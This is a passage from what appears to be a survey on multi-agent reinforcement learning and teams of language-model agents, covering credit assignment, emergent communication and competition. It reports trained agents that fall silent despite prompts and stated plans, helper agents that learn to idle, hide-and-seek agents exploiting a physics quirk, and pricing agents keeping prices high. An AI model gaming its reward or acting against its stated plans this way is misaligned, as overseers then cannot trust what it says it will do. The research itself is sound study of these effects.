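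The silent agents do not seem to have reasoned their way to silence. Near the end of the individual-reward run, agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% of turns they planned to send their number. The silence often began when a teammate's message arrived before an agent's first action. Early on, a typical agent wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning before that action, which left time for a message to arrive. About 40% of the agents interrupted this way never sent their own number, compared with about 12% of the others. They read the message, and their later turns were about the inbox.

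Under the shared reward, training shortened the agents' opening thought to about 65 words, and they sent their numbers before anything could interrupt them. Under individual rewards, the share of interrupted agents that stayed silent rose to 54%. The silence began by accident but happened to earn a reward, and training apparently reinforced it.

Jha and colleagues gave agents the same prompt under both rewards, saying that everyone would share the reward and that there was no bonus for being individually correct. The agents trained on individual rewards fell silent anyway. The actual payoffs correctly predicted this behaviour, while the prompt and the agents' stated plans were misleading.

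### Teams larger than the ones in training

The two tasks also scale differently. Suppose each agent's number reaches a particular teammate, and ends up correctly recorded, with probability $q$. That teammate needs $N-1$ such transfers to go right, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$ if they are independent. With $N$ possible recipients, the chance that at least one has all the numbers is

$$P_{\text{coord}}(N) \le \min\left(1,\; Nq^{N-1}\right)$$

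In the maze, if each independent searcher succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is

$$P_{\text{search}}(N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose each transfer succeeds with probability $q = 0.7$. A given recipient then has everything 34% of the time with four agents, but only 0.5% of the time with sixteen. The chance that at least one of the sixteen has everything is at most 7.6%. (For four agents, the same bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.) To keep a given recipient's chance at 34% with sixteen agents, each transfer would have to be about 93% reliable. By contrast, if independent searchers each succeed with probability $p = 0.3$, at least one succeeds 76% of the time with four searchers and 99.7% of the time with sixteen.

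When Jha and colleagues ran the trained models in larger teams, the shared-reward model led the individual-reward model in the number task by 85 points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every method did poorly with sixteen. The habit of broadcasting once carried over to larger teams, but it did not make up for the greater number of things that had to go right.

In the maze, communicating teams were compared with the best of $N$ agents trained alone, a baseline that improved with every added agent. The team led by 9 points with four agents and by 7 with six, but only the lead with six remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lead was under 1 point with eight agents, and there was no difference with sixteen. When tested alone, an agent trained in a team did 8 points worse than one trained alone, so team training had partly replaced the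 skill of searching alone with reliance on teammates.

These findings come from two tasks, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a single training run per condition. The error bars cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. An 80-point difference between rewards with a visible mechanism behind it is probably not due to chance, but some of the smaller maze differences could be.

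### The weak signal in a shared reward

A shared reward removes the incentive to hold back, but gives each agent very little information about its own contribution to the result. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) measured this drawback with 168 simple learners in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Every week, each agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors adds $y\,e^{-y/6}$ to the group's total. This amount peaks at six visitors, so there are far too many agents for seven nights.

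The researchers tried three rewards. One group of agents received the whole group's total. Another received equal shares of whatever their chosen night produced. In the third group, each agent received the difference it made:

$$D_i = G(\text{all choices}) - G(\text{all choices except agent } i\text{'s})$$

where $G$ is the group's total. The researchers called this the "wonderful life" reward, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. It is now more often called a difference reward.

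When an agent joins a night that already has six visitors, the night's contribution falls from 2.207 to 2.180, so the agent's difference reward is −0.027. An equal share would give it 0.31, far more than the almost zero share it would get on a packed night. Agents with equal shares therefore kept crowding into the good nights until all seven were bad, with about 24 visitors each. Agents with difference rewards found the best arrangement for the group, a rather odd one in which six agents went on each of six nights and the remaining 132 went on the seventh. After 2,000 weeks, the typical total was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the shared reward and 13.05 with difference rewards.

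The shared reward also eventually led to the best total, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. When 167 other agents are also changing their choices, an agent can barely detect the effect of its own choice on the total. With fewer agents, the shared reward did well.

Subtracting the second term makes the signal clearer without changing which choices are good, because that term does not depend on what agent $i$ does. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that any quantity unaffected by the agent's own move can be subtracted from the team's reward, and a move that raises the agent's reward will still raise the team's. The hard part is calculating what to subtract. Removing one visitor from the bar is simple because there is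 a formula, but deleting one agent's messages from the transcript of a team of language models doesn't reveal what the others would have written without them.

Later methods learned an estimate instead. The algorithm COMA, for example, trains a network to estimate the team's expected reward, then averages that estimate over the actions one agent might have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. Subtracting this average, called a counterfactual baseline, from the estimate for the chosen action shows whether that action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. Value factorisation splits the estimated value of a joint action into one piece per agent, so that each agent can choose its action using only its own piece.

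The simplest factorisation adds the pieces together. This cannot represent the left-right game, with its reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Call the pieces $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The two matching outcomes require

$$Q_1(L)+Q_2(L)+Q_1(R)+Q_2(R)=20$$

and the two mismatches require the same four numbers to add up to 0. No choice of pieces can satisfy both, so the method loses exactly the information that the agents need to match.

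Specialised methods for estimating each agent's contribution turned out to matter less than many researchers had expected. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, and gave every agent the team's reward without dividing up the credit. They tested PPO on simple coordination tasks, battles in the strategy game StarCraft, a football simulator and the card game Hanabi. In most cases, it matched or beat the specialised methods with a similar amount of experience. In one football exercise, PPO scored in 88% of attempts, while QMix, a leading factorisation method, scored in 8%. On most of the easier StarCraft maps, both won nearly every battle.

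PPO does subtract a prediction of the reward. It trains a second network to make this prediction from the current situation, then reinforces actions according to whether the result beat the prediction. In a StarCraft battle with 27 learning agents, PPO won up to 94% of battles when this network had information about the whole battlefield and 70% when it had only one agent's view, while QMix won 39%. So the bar experiment and the PPO results are compatible. A shared reward gives a noisy signal, but enough experience and a reasonable prediction can average out much of the noise, at least in groups of a few dozen or fewer. Jha and colleagues relied on this when they compared whole teams, and the training in *Avalon-M1* likewise did not estimate any agent's contribution.

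### Idle agents

Sometimes the noise in the shared reward doesn't average out, and one agent learns to do nothing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the field's open problems, describes how this "lazy agent" problem can start. After one agent learns something useful, the other may disrupt it by trying something new and lower their shared reward, so training discourages the second agent from exploring and favours standing still.

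The same pattern has appeared in language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving maths problems. One plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both are the same model with different prompts, and both receive credit for the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank, summarised what the planner had written, or copied it.

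The researchers measured this by blocking the model from attending to one agent's turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the turn had contributed little. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the second agent's influence shrank as training went on. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. That is too small to show that idleness did harm, but it suggests that training two agents together brought no benefit. Adding an instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the second agent's influence.

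The shared reward may not be the main culprit. ReMA's training formula divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. Take two conversations that both reach the right answer, one in two turns and one in six. Each turn in the short conversation has a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short conversation's turns three times as strongly. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be short early in training, which gave idleness a head start. (Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are also discouraged less than long ones, but the same arithmetic implies that they are discouraged more. The push towards brevity should therefore come from the successes.)

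Zhang and colleagues removed the division, which reduced the idleness but did not eliminate it. They then added credit for turns that influenced what came next, averaging over similar turns in different conversations to get a steadier estimate. This brings back individual credit, using influence on the partner as a proxy for contribution to the answer. The proxy is imperfect because a misleading turn can also be very influential.

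The prediction that a shared reward makes every agent contribute seems to hold only when the team needs all of them. In the number task, the team usually fails if any agent stays silent, so training on the shared reward evened out who sent messages. ReMA's planner could often solve the whole problem by itself, and the prediction seems to fail there.

### Paying for teamwork directly

The developers of *Kimi K2.5* ran into a related problem. Training only the orchestrator spared them from dividing up credit, but the orchestrator could still ignore its frozen helpers and do everything itself, which the developers call "serial collapse". They therefore used a reward with three parts:

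$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting helpers, the middle part for subtasks that the helpers complete, and the last part for the quality of the final result. Without the middle part, the orchestrator could earn the first reward by launching many helpers with no useful work to do. The developers lowered $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counted. As in the climbing game, some actions look bad until agents learn to use them well, and the bonuses get the orchestrator to try them.

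The developers also limited the length of an episode, which they measured by adding the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest helper in each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three helpers that need 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 13 steps. Dividing the helpers' 21 steps evenly would reduce that to 8. The orchestrator therefore benefits from splitting work well but gains little from just adding helpers. On broad search tasks, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the full algorithm is not public, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

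*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from September, describes a similar mixture for a lead agent that can create teammates. All of them edit the same copy of a software project and can message each other while they work. The reward combines task performance with a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps. The penalty should discourage messages that only keep teammates waiting. Unlike Kimi's bonus, this one isn't described as fading, so communication may keep earning a reward of its own until training ends.

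Agents trained on the team's result will probably delegate and communicate more, but this hardly counts as emergent behaviour when the objective rewards it. Jha and colleagues gave no bonus for messages, but their agents still learned to send them in the number task.

The DeepSeek teams beat single agents at every deadline on two sets of programming tasks. On the first, the best team result came after eight hours, when 30.0% of attempts nearly or fully solved the task, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. On the second, teams scored 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents scored 28.2%. The developers call these results preliminary, and they compared the strongest team set-up they had observed with the strongest single-agent one. A team can also use more computing than one agent by the same deadline. Since no team was trained without the bonus for collaborating, the experiment can't show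 how much of the improvement came from that bonus.

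## What does communication change?

In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller informs the second by pushing a number to 5 or −5, which also changes the state and adds to the penalty. A message on a separate channel does not change the state or add to the penalty. It has an effect only if another agent reads it and acts differently, so an agent can use it to report what it has seen or plans to do before committing to an action. However, an agent can send a false message as easily as a true one.

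Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free, non-binding and unverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can be credible, but that they don't generally lead to efficient results.

### When to believe a free message

Dean's (2017) lecture slides, also titled *Cheap Talk*, give an example similar to the stag hunt. Each villager either hunts or stays at home. If everyone hunts, each gains 1, and otherwise nobody gains anything. Each villager who hunts also loses an amount known only to that villager, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a little over 1, say 1.1.

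Suppose four villagers can't talk to each other. If everyone with a cost below 1 planned to hunt, a villager's three companions would all turn up only 75% of the time. Villagers with costs above 0.75 would then stay at home, which lowers the chance of all three companions turning up to 32%. That makes more villagers drop out, and the only equilibrium is the one where nobody hunts.

If each villager first announces "yes" or "no", there is an equilibrium in which villagers say yes if their own cost is at most 1 and hunt only if everyone said yes. They don't gain by lying, because a villager with a higher cost doesn't want to hunt anyway, and one with a lower cost who says no only cancels a worthwhile hunt. All four now hunt about 68% of the time, with the same costs and rewards as before.

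Unfortunately, everyone ignoring the announcements and staying at home is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this babbling. It is always possible with cheap talk, because senders have no reason to make their messages informative if nobody is listening.

The villagers' interests are close enough for complete honesty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests only partly agree. Suppose a sender sees a number between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be as close as possible, but the sender wants it to be 5 too high. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 5 to them, and the receiver would learn to subtract it again. Exact reports can't survive this, but vague ones can. In the most informative equilibrium there are three:

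| Report | True number | Receiver's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Middle | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| High | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

At each boundary, the sender has no preference between the two adjacent reports. When the number is 13.3, for example, the sender would like a guess of 18.3, and the two reports lead to guesses of 6.7 and 30, which are equally far from 18.3. This condition makes each band wider than the one below it by 20, four times the sender's bias of 5, so a fourth band would not fit. With a bias of 20, only two reports are possible, one for numbers below 10 and one for numbers above it. With a bias of 25 or more, messages carry no information.

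Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages always divide the range into bands like this, under standard assumptions. If both sides use the most informative equilibrium, the receiver also does better the closer their preferences are. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

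When agents share a reward, the sender and receiver have no conflicting interests, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. Babbling, where messages carry no information and receivers ignore them, is also an equilibrium, and agents that begin training without a common code start there.

### Agents that invent a code

An untrained speaker sends symbols at random, so the listener learns to ignore them, and the speaker then gets no reward for making them informative. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two approaches. In one, a message was a discrete symbol that the agent chose like any other action, and the speaker learned only from the team's reward. In the other, the channel carried real numbers during training, so the training procedure could calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the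 listener's error and adjust the speaker's network accordingly. This is called passing gradients through the channel. After training, the agents switched to discrete symbols. Gradients gave the speaker much more detailed feedback than a single reward, and agents trained with them learned better codes.

Many later experiments used referential games, in which a speaker must identify something for a listener. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed two agents the same pair of pictures but told only the speaker which was the target. The speaker sent one symbol, the listener picked a picture, and both earned a reward if it was the target. The agents learned to play well, but their symbols matched human categories only loosely. Mixing in some training on labelled pictures brought the symbols closer to human words.

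*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which one agent had to find out two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, by questioning another agent that could see it. With a large vocabulary, the answering agent could give each object its own codeword. These codewords earned full reward in training but were of little use for new combinations of properties. The agents developed separate symbols for separate properties only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed the answering agent's memory of the conversation.

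*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) lists other differences from human language. For instance, people use short expressions for frequent meanings, but trained speakers tend to use the full message length because longer messages are easier for the listener to tell apart. Codes with reusable parts do appear when experimenters periodically reset the agents, which favours codes that new agents can learn easily.

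Agents may also fail to develop a useful way to communicate. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a treasure hunt in which one agent could easily locate the treasure but never reach it, while its partner could reach it but had to search. Both received a reward of 1 when they succeeded, and they could communicate using five symbols. Only about 28% of training runs with communication did better than the best of 50 runs without it. Adding training terms that encouraged agents to send informative messages, or to attend to the messages they received, made success more common but didn't guarantee it.

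### One channel, two rewards

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested how common interest affects communication. They trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value from 0 to 10 for each type of item. The agents took turns to propose a division or accept the other's last proposal. If they didn't agree by a deadline, set at random between 4 and 10 turns, both got nothing.

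Some pairs of agents could see each other's proposals, some could exchange nonbinding messages made of arbitrary symbols (a form of cheap talk), some could do both, and some could do neither. A proposal bound its proposer once the other agent accepted it. An agent that couldn't see a proposal had to decide whether to accept it without knowing its terms. Self-interested agents each earned the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents shared a reward equal to the combined value of both agents' items.

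The table shows how much of the best possible joint value the agents achieved. Each range covers the middle half of games.

| What the agents could exchange | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 81–95% | 89–100% |
| Symbols | 61–94% | 100% |
| Both | 81–95% | 88–100% |
| Nothing | 62–97% | 93–100% |

The self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols, averaging 75% of the best joint value with them and 77% with no channel. Most of their messages repeated one symbol, and the agent that took everything varied from game to game. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they bargained. Each gave up part of its opening demand and ended with more than half of the value it could have had.

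Prosocial agents averaged 99% with symbols and 95% with no channel. The improvement is small because a pair with a shared reward can do well by having one agent take everything it values. But the messages clearly had content, because a separate classifier could recover the second agent's private values from the symbols 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It could recover the first agent's values only 26% of the time, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. In one game, the first agent initially sought the only strawberry, which was worth 9 to it and 10 to its partner. After one message from the partner, it proposed to give the strawberry up.

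These results agree with the direction of Crawford and Sobel's theory, but the theory doesn't explain why the self-interested agents said nothing useful. Their interests overlapped whenever they valued different items, so vague but honest talk might have been possible. Cao and colleagues suspect that one cause was that the agents couldn't remember earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a similar failure of cheap talk among self-interested agents in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps.

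### Informative messages that nobody uses

Varied messages don't prove that agents are communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. Most measures researchers used at the time detected only signalling.

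Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each with its own reward, on games like those in the earlier tables, with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents could see all the payoffs. They exchanged one symbol each and then acted at the same time. One agent's symbol predicted its next action well, as if the agent were announcing its plans.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced every message throughout training with a random symbol before it arrived. The messages could no longer help the agents receiving them, yet the symbols the agents originally sent still matched their own actions about as well. In the smallest games, the mutual information between symbol and action, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was 0.202 with normal messages and 0.198 with scrambled ones.

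The signalling was a side effect of using the same layers to produce both the action and the message. Selecting good actions required those layers to group situations by the best action, and the messages reflected that grouping. When the researchers gave the two outputs separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

To test for listening, one has to intervene. Lowe and colleagues held a situation $o$ fixed, substituted each possible message $m$, and checked whether the listener's probability of each action $a$ changed. The idea is to measure

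$$I(o) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid o, m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid o, m)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

where $p(m)$ is how often the speaker would send $m$ in that situation and $p(a \mid o)$ is the listener's average behaviour across those messages. If the listener goes left 70% of the time whatever the message, every fraction equals 1 and the total is zero. In 89% of the games with two actions per agent, and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the message made almost no difference.

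A test of whether the listener uses messages has to examine one game at a time. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to any given message is left as often as right, so averaging over games would show no link between message and reply even though the listener uses every message.

Comparing scores is less precise. If agents trained with a communication channel score higher than agents trained without one, they are probably using it. A drop in score when the channel is cut after training is weaker evidence, because the unfamiliar input alone could cause it.

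### Language models that share discoveries

Language models already share a language, so teams of them don't need to invent one. They still have to send the right information and respond sensibly to what they receive.

The most direct test is to train the same team with and without a communication channel. When Jha and colleagues did this in their maze, the teams trained without messaging did worse. Communication also cut repeated work by nearly half.

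*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Jongho Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) used frozen models, which can learn from one another only while working on the task. All the agents received the same instructions and had no assigned roles. They posted findings, failures and scores to a shared log. The instructions were to start with different approaches and to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

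One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid games that come without instructions. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually fails these games, to leave room for improvement, since newer models solve them easily. Teams of three finished 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and it took 33 independent agents to match them. These gains came from a few games. In one, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

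Jongho Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has $m$ stages, and agent $i$ would need time $X_{ij}$ for stage $j$. The best of $k$ independent agents and a team that shares each breakthrough finish in

$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_{i \le k} \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i \le k} X_{ij}$$

If one agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and another needs 8 and 2, each takes 10 hours alone. Together they take 3 hours. The model assumes that agents can recognise a breakthrough and pass it on without losing any time.

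Three agents built on each other's work when they wrote a program for packing irregular pieces into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its implementation was slow. A teammate rebuilt the method from the description in their log and made it fast enough to be useful. The third agent extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The program scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous record.

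Reading and writing messages takes effort that helps agents only later. On the grid games, independent agents did better than communicating agents until each agent had generated about 400,000 tokens. The researchers also tested a five-agent team on two games where teams normally did well, giving each member only a fifth of the usual number of moves. The team did worse than one agent with the full allowance.

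Copying can also cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a task has ten stages, each of which takes a lone agent an hour on average, with the random waiting times that Jongho Park and colleagues assume. Five agents that share each breakthrough and then search independently need 2 hours on average. If they copy each other so closely that they amount to two independent searchers, they need 5. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a compromise in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, which is to run many small teams that don't communicate with each other and keep the best result. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 agents working separately. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and it did worse than the small teams on all four.

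Sharing is less useful when agents can't tell whether a teammate has made progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, communicating pairs of agents succeeded 60.7% of the time, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. The gap is less than two tasks, and the comparison favours the independent agents because the official grader picks the better of their two results. Still, communication didn't give the large advantage it had in the grid games. The grader runs only at the end, and the checks available earlier can be misleading. In one task, for example, the agents could check that they had found an eigenvalue of a matrix but not that it was the right one. Jongho Park and colleagues think the same problem explains why agents in earlier studies gave in to a wrong majority or compromised between experts and non-experts.

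### Language models that hold different facts

Agents may also start with different pieces of the answer, as in the number task. In *TeamGym*, Chanwoo Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems of this kind from legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together determine the answer, all of which are needed. In a payroll tax question, one such fact is George's payment of $5,012.

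One study compared a single model that had all the facts with a team in which each member had one fact. A coordinator questioned the members one at a time and made the decision. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, the teams' success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower than the single model's. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in source documents.

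Some of this loss comes from how the agents communicate. On two of the legal collections, raising the limit on messages from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55% to 79%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Narrow questions from coordinators also caused some of the loss. On the finance problems, teams that spoke in a fixed order beat teams with a coordinator by 18 points when each member had one fact, and by 31 points when one member had all the facts but one. In the second case, the coordinator usually called on the member with the most facts but asked for only some of them. The extra 13-point gap disappeared when the researchers replaced the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute."

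Useless messages did far more damage. In 44 tax problems, one member had all the facts but one, and some members had none. When the members without facts received source documents, they sent messages about those documents, and the teams succeeded only 21% of the time. The researchers deleted those messages, kept the others word for word, and had the model decide again. Success rose to 69%. Deleting messages from members who had received no documents made no significant difference. Like Lowe and colleagues' test, this one intervened on the messages, but here the listener was influenced by messages it should have ignored. The test doesn't show whether the messages did harm by contradicting the facts, distracting from them or making the transcript too long.

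Members who read earlier messages can combine facts, but they can also build on mistakes. When the members were the larger of two Qwen3 models, adding correct inferences that combined information raised the success rate by 8 to 18 points, while removing sentences that relied on an earlier error raised it by 6 to 8. When a Qwen3 model made the decision, teams did better if members spoke in turn and read each other's messages first, but when GPT-5.5 decided, they did better if everyone answered at once. This may be because GPT-5.5 needed less help combining the facts.

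Chanwoo Park and colleagues also trained a small model with a reward based only on the final decision. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. When teams of four worked on new finance problems, the average score rose from 26% to 41%. In the run the researchers examined closely, the share of discussions in which everyone spoke rose from 63% to 83%, although the reward didn't mention participation. On a separate set of problems, replacing an untrained team's discussion with a trained team's raised the score by about 7 points. Having the trained model instead of the untrained one make the decision from the same discussion brought no significant gain.

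More participation did not always mean more information. On the new four-member problems, the trained teams' discussions did not contain a significantly larger share of the necessary facts. In another experiment, the researchers trained a coordinator and its team on contracts and tested them on merger agreements. After training, every member spoke in all 26 problems, up from 20, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

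## What does competition change?

In competition, an agent can gain by making another agent do worse. Its rivals keep learning, as partners do, but they learn how to beat it. Either effect can change how agents behave while the reward formula stays the same.

### Scarcity and aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives 1 point to the agent that collects it and grows back after a while. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so firing the beam helps an agent only by letting it collect apples while its rival is away.

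The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, but kept the reward the same. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most often when apples were scarce and removals were long. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, removing the rival brought no benefit, and the agents didn't learn to do it.

No single move in this game counts as cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues applied those labels to whole policies. They took peaceful policies from the plentiful settings and aggressive ones from the scarce settings, and played them against each other. Let $R$ be what each agent earns when both are peaceful and $P$ what each earns when both are aggressive. When the two types meet, the aggressive agent earns $T$ and the peaceful one $S$. The game is a "sequential social dilemma" if

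$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The third condition means that players do better by staying at peace than by taking turns exploiting each other. Players have a motive of greed when $T > R$ and a motive of fear when $P > S$. With $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$ and $T = 4$, both motives are present and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Most versions of the apple game that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas.

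In a second game, two wolves hunt a prey, and a capture pays more if both are close by. Some versions of this game were also prisoner's dilemmas, yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunt. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A table of payoffs omits this difficulty, so it can't predict the difference. *SocialJax* (2025) is a recent test suite built on games of this kind.

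### Strategies and counter-strategies

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents aren't rewarded directly for using objects.

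The teams went through six stages:

| Episodes so far (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
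| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each new strategy gave the other side a reason to learn something it had not needed before. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because the agents create new challenges for each other as they learn.

The researchers had expected no new strategies after agents learned to lock the ramps. Riding a box works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can hold onto it and move it along. This could not be predicted from the reward alone. Predicting it would have required noticing a quirk in the physics that the designers had overlooked.

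The sequence also depended on the training setup. With less variation in the starting layout, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders ended up running away with a box as a movable shield. Training with the smallest batches of experience never converged. The reward did not track the agents' progress. The hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

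To test whether competition was responsible, the researchers also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes a good deal when the reward counted only the boxes' locations, but much less when it counted everything they could observe. Competition seems to have directed the hide-and-seek agents towards useful objects without anyone choosing those objects in advance. However, the agents without opponents also had a different reward, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of competition from that of the reward.

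Competition between teams can also produce cooperation within them. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained agents to play two-a-side football. They rewarded goals, penalised conceding, and added small bonuses for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. They did not reward passing. At first, both members of a team rushed at the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance.

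In one test, an agent had the ball, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion training steps, the agent tried to dribble past the opponents. After 80 billion, it looked for a pass, and its choice depended on where the teammate was.

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, match results changed the objective during training, so the original reward doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. The researchers trained a population of 32 agents, drew teammates and opponents from it at random, and replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones. The changes included the weight given to each part of the reward, and the bonus for chasing the ball soon became less important.

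Even a precise measure of a team's strength against one opponent didn't show how well it would do against another. Among three teams the researchers used as test opponents, A avoided defeat against B in 60% of matches, B against C in 71%, and C against A in 65%. Which team looks best therefore depends on which others are playing, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

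Pricing is the best-studied case of competition between learning programs, partly because economic theory provides a clear benchmark. In Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price and buyers decide what to buy. If the products are identical and the sellers meet only once, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the price falls to about cost. If the products differ somewhat, the competitive price is above cost but below what a monopolist would charge.

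Sellers that meet repeatedly have a reason not to undercut, since it may start a price war. Suppose a seller earns $\pi_C$ per period while prices stay high, $\pi_D$ in the one period when it undercuts, and $\pi_P$ in each period afterwards. With discount factor $\gamma$, keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \pi_D + \frac{\gamma\,\pi_P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D - \pi_P}.$$

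If two sellers split a profit of 10, undercutting captures almost all of it, and a price war leaves nothing, then the sellers can sustain high prices in equilibrium only when their discount factor $\gamma$ is at least about 1/2. Sellers this patient can also sustain low prices, so the reward alone doesn't determine the price.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested which prices simple learning agents would reach. Each of two agents received only its own profit. They couldn't communicate and began with no knowledge of the market. They used Q-learning, which extends the update rule from the climbing game to situations that change:

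$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

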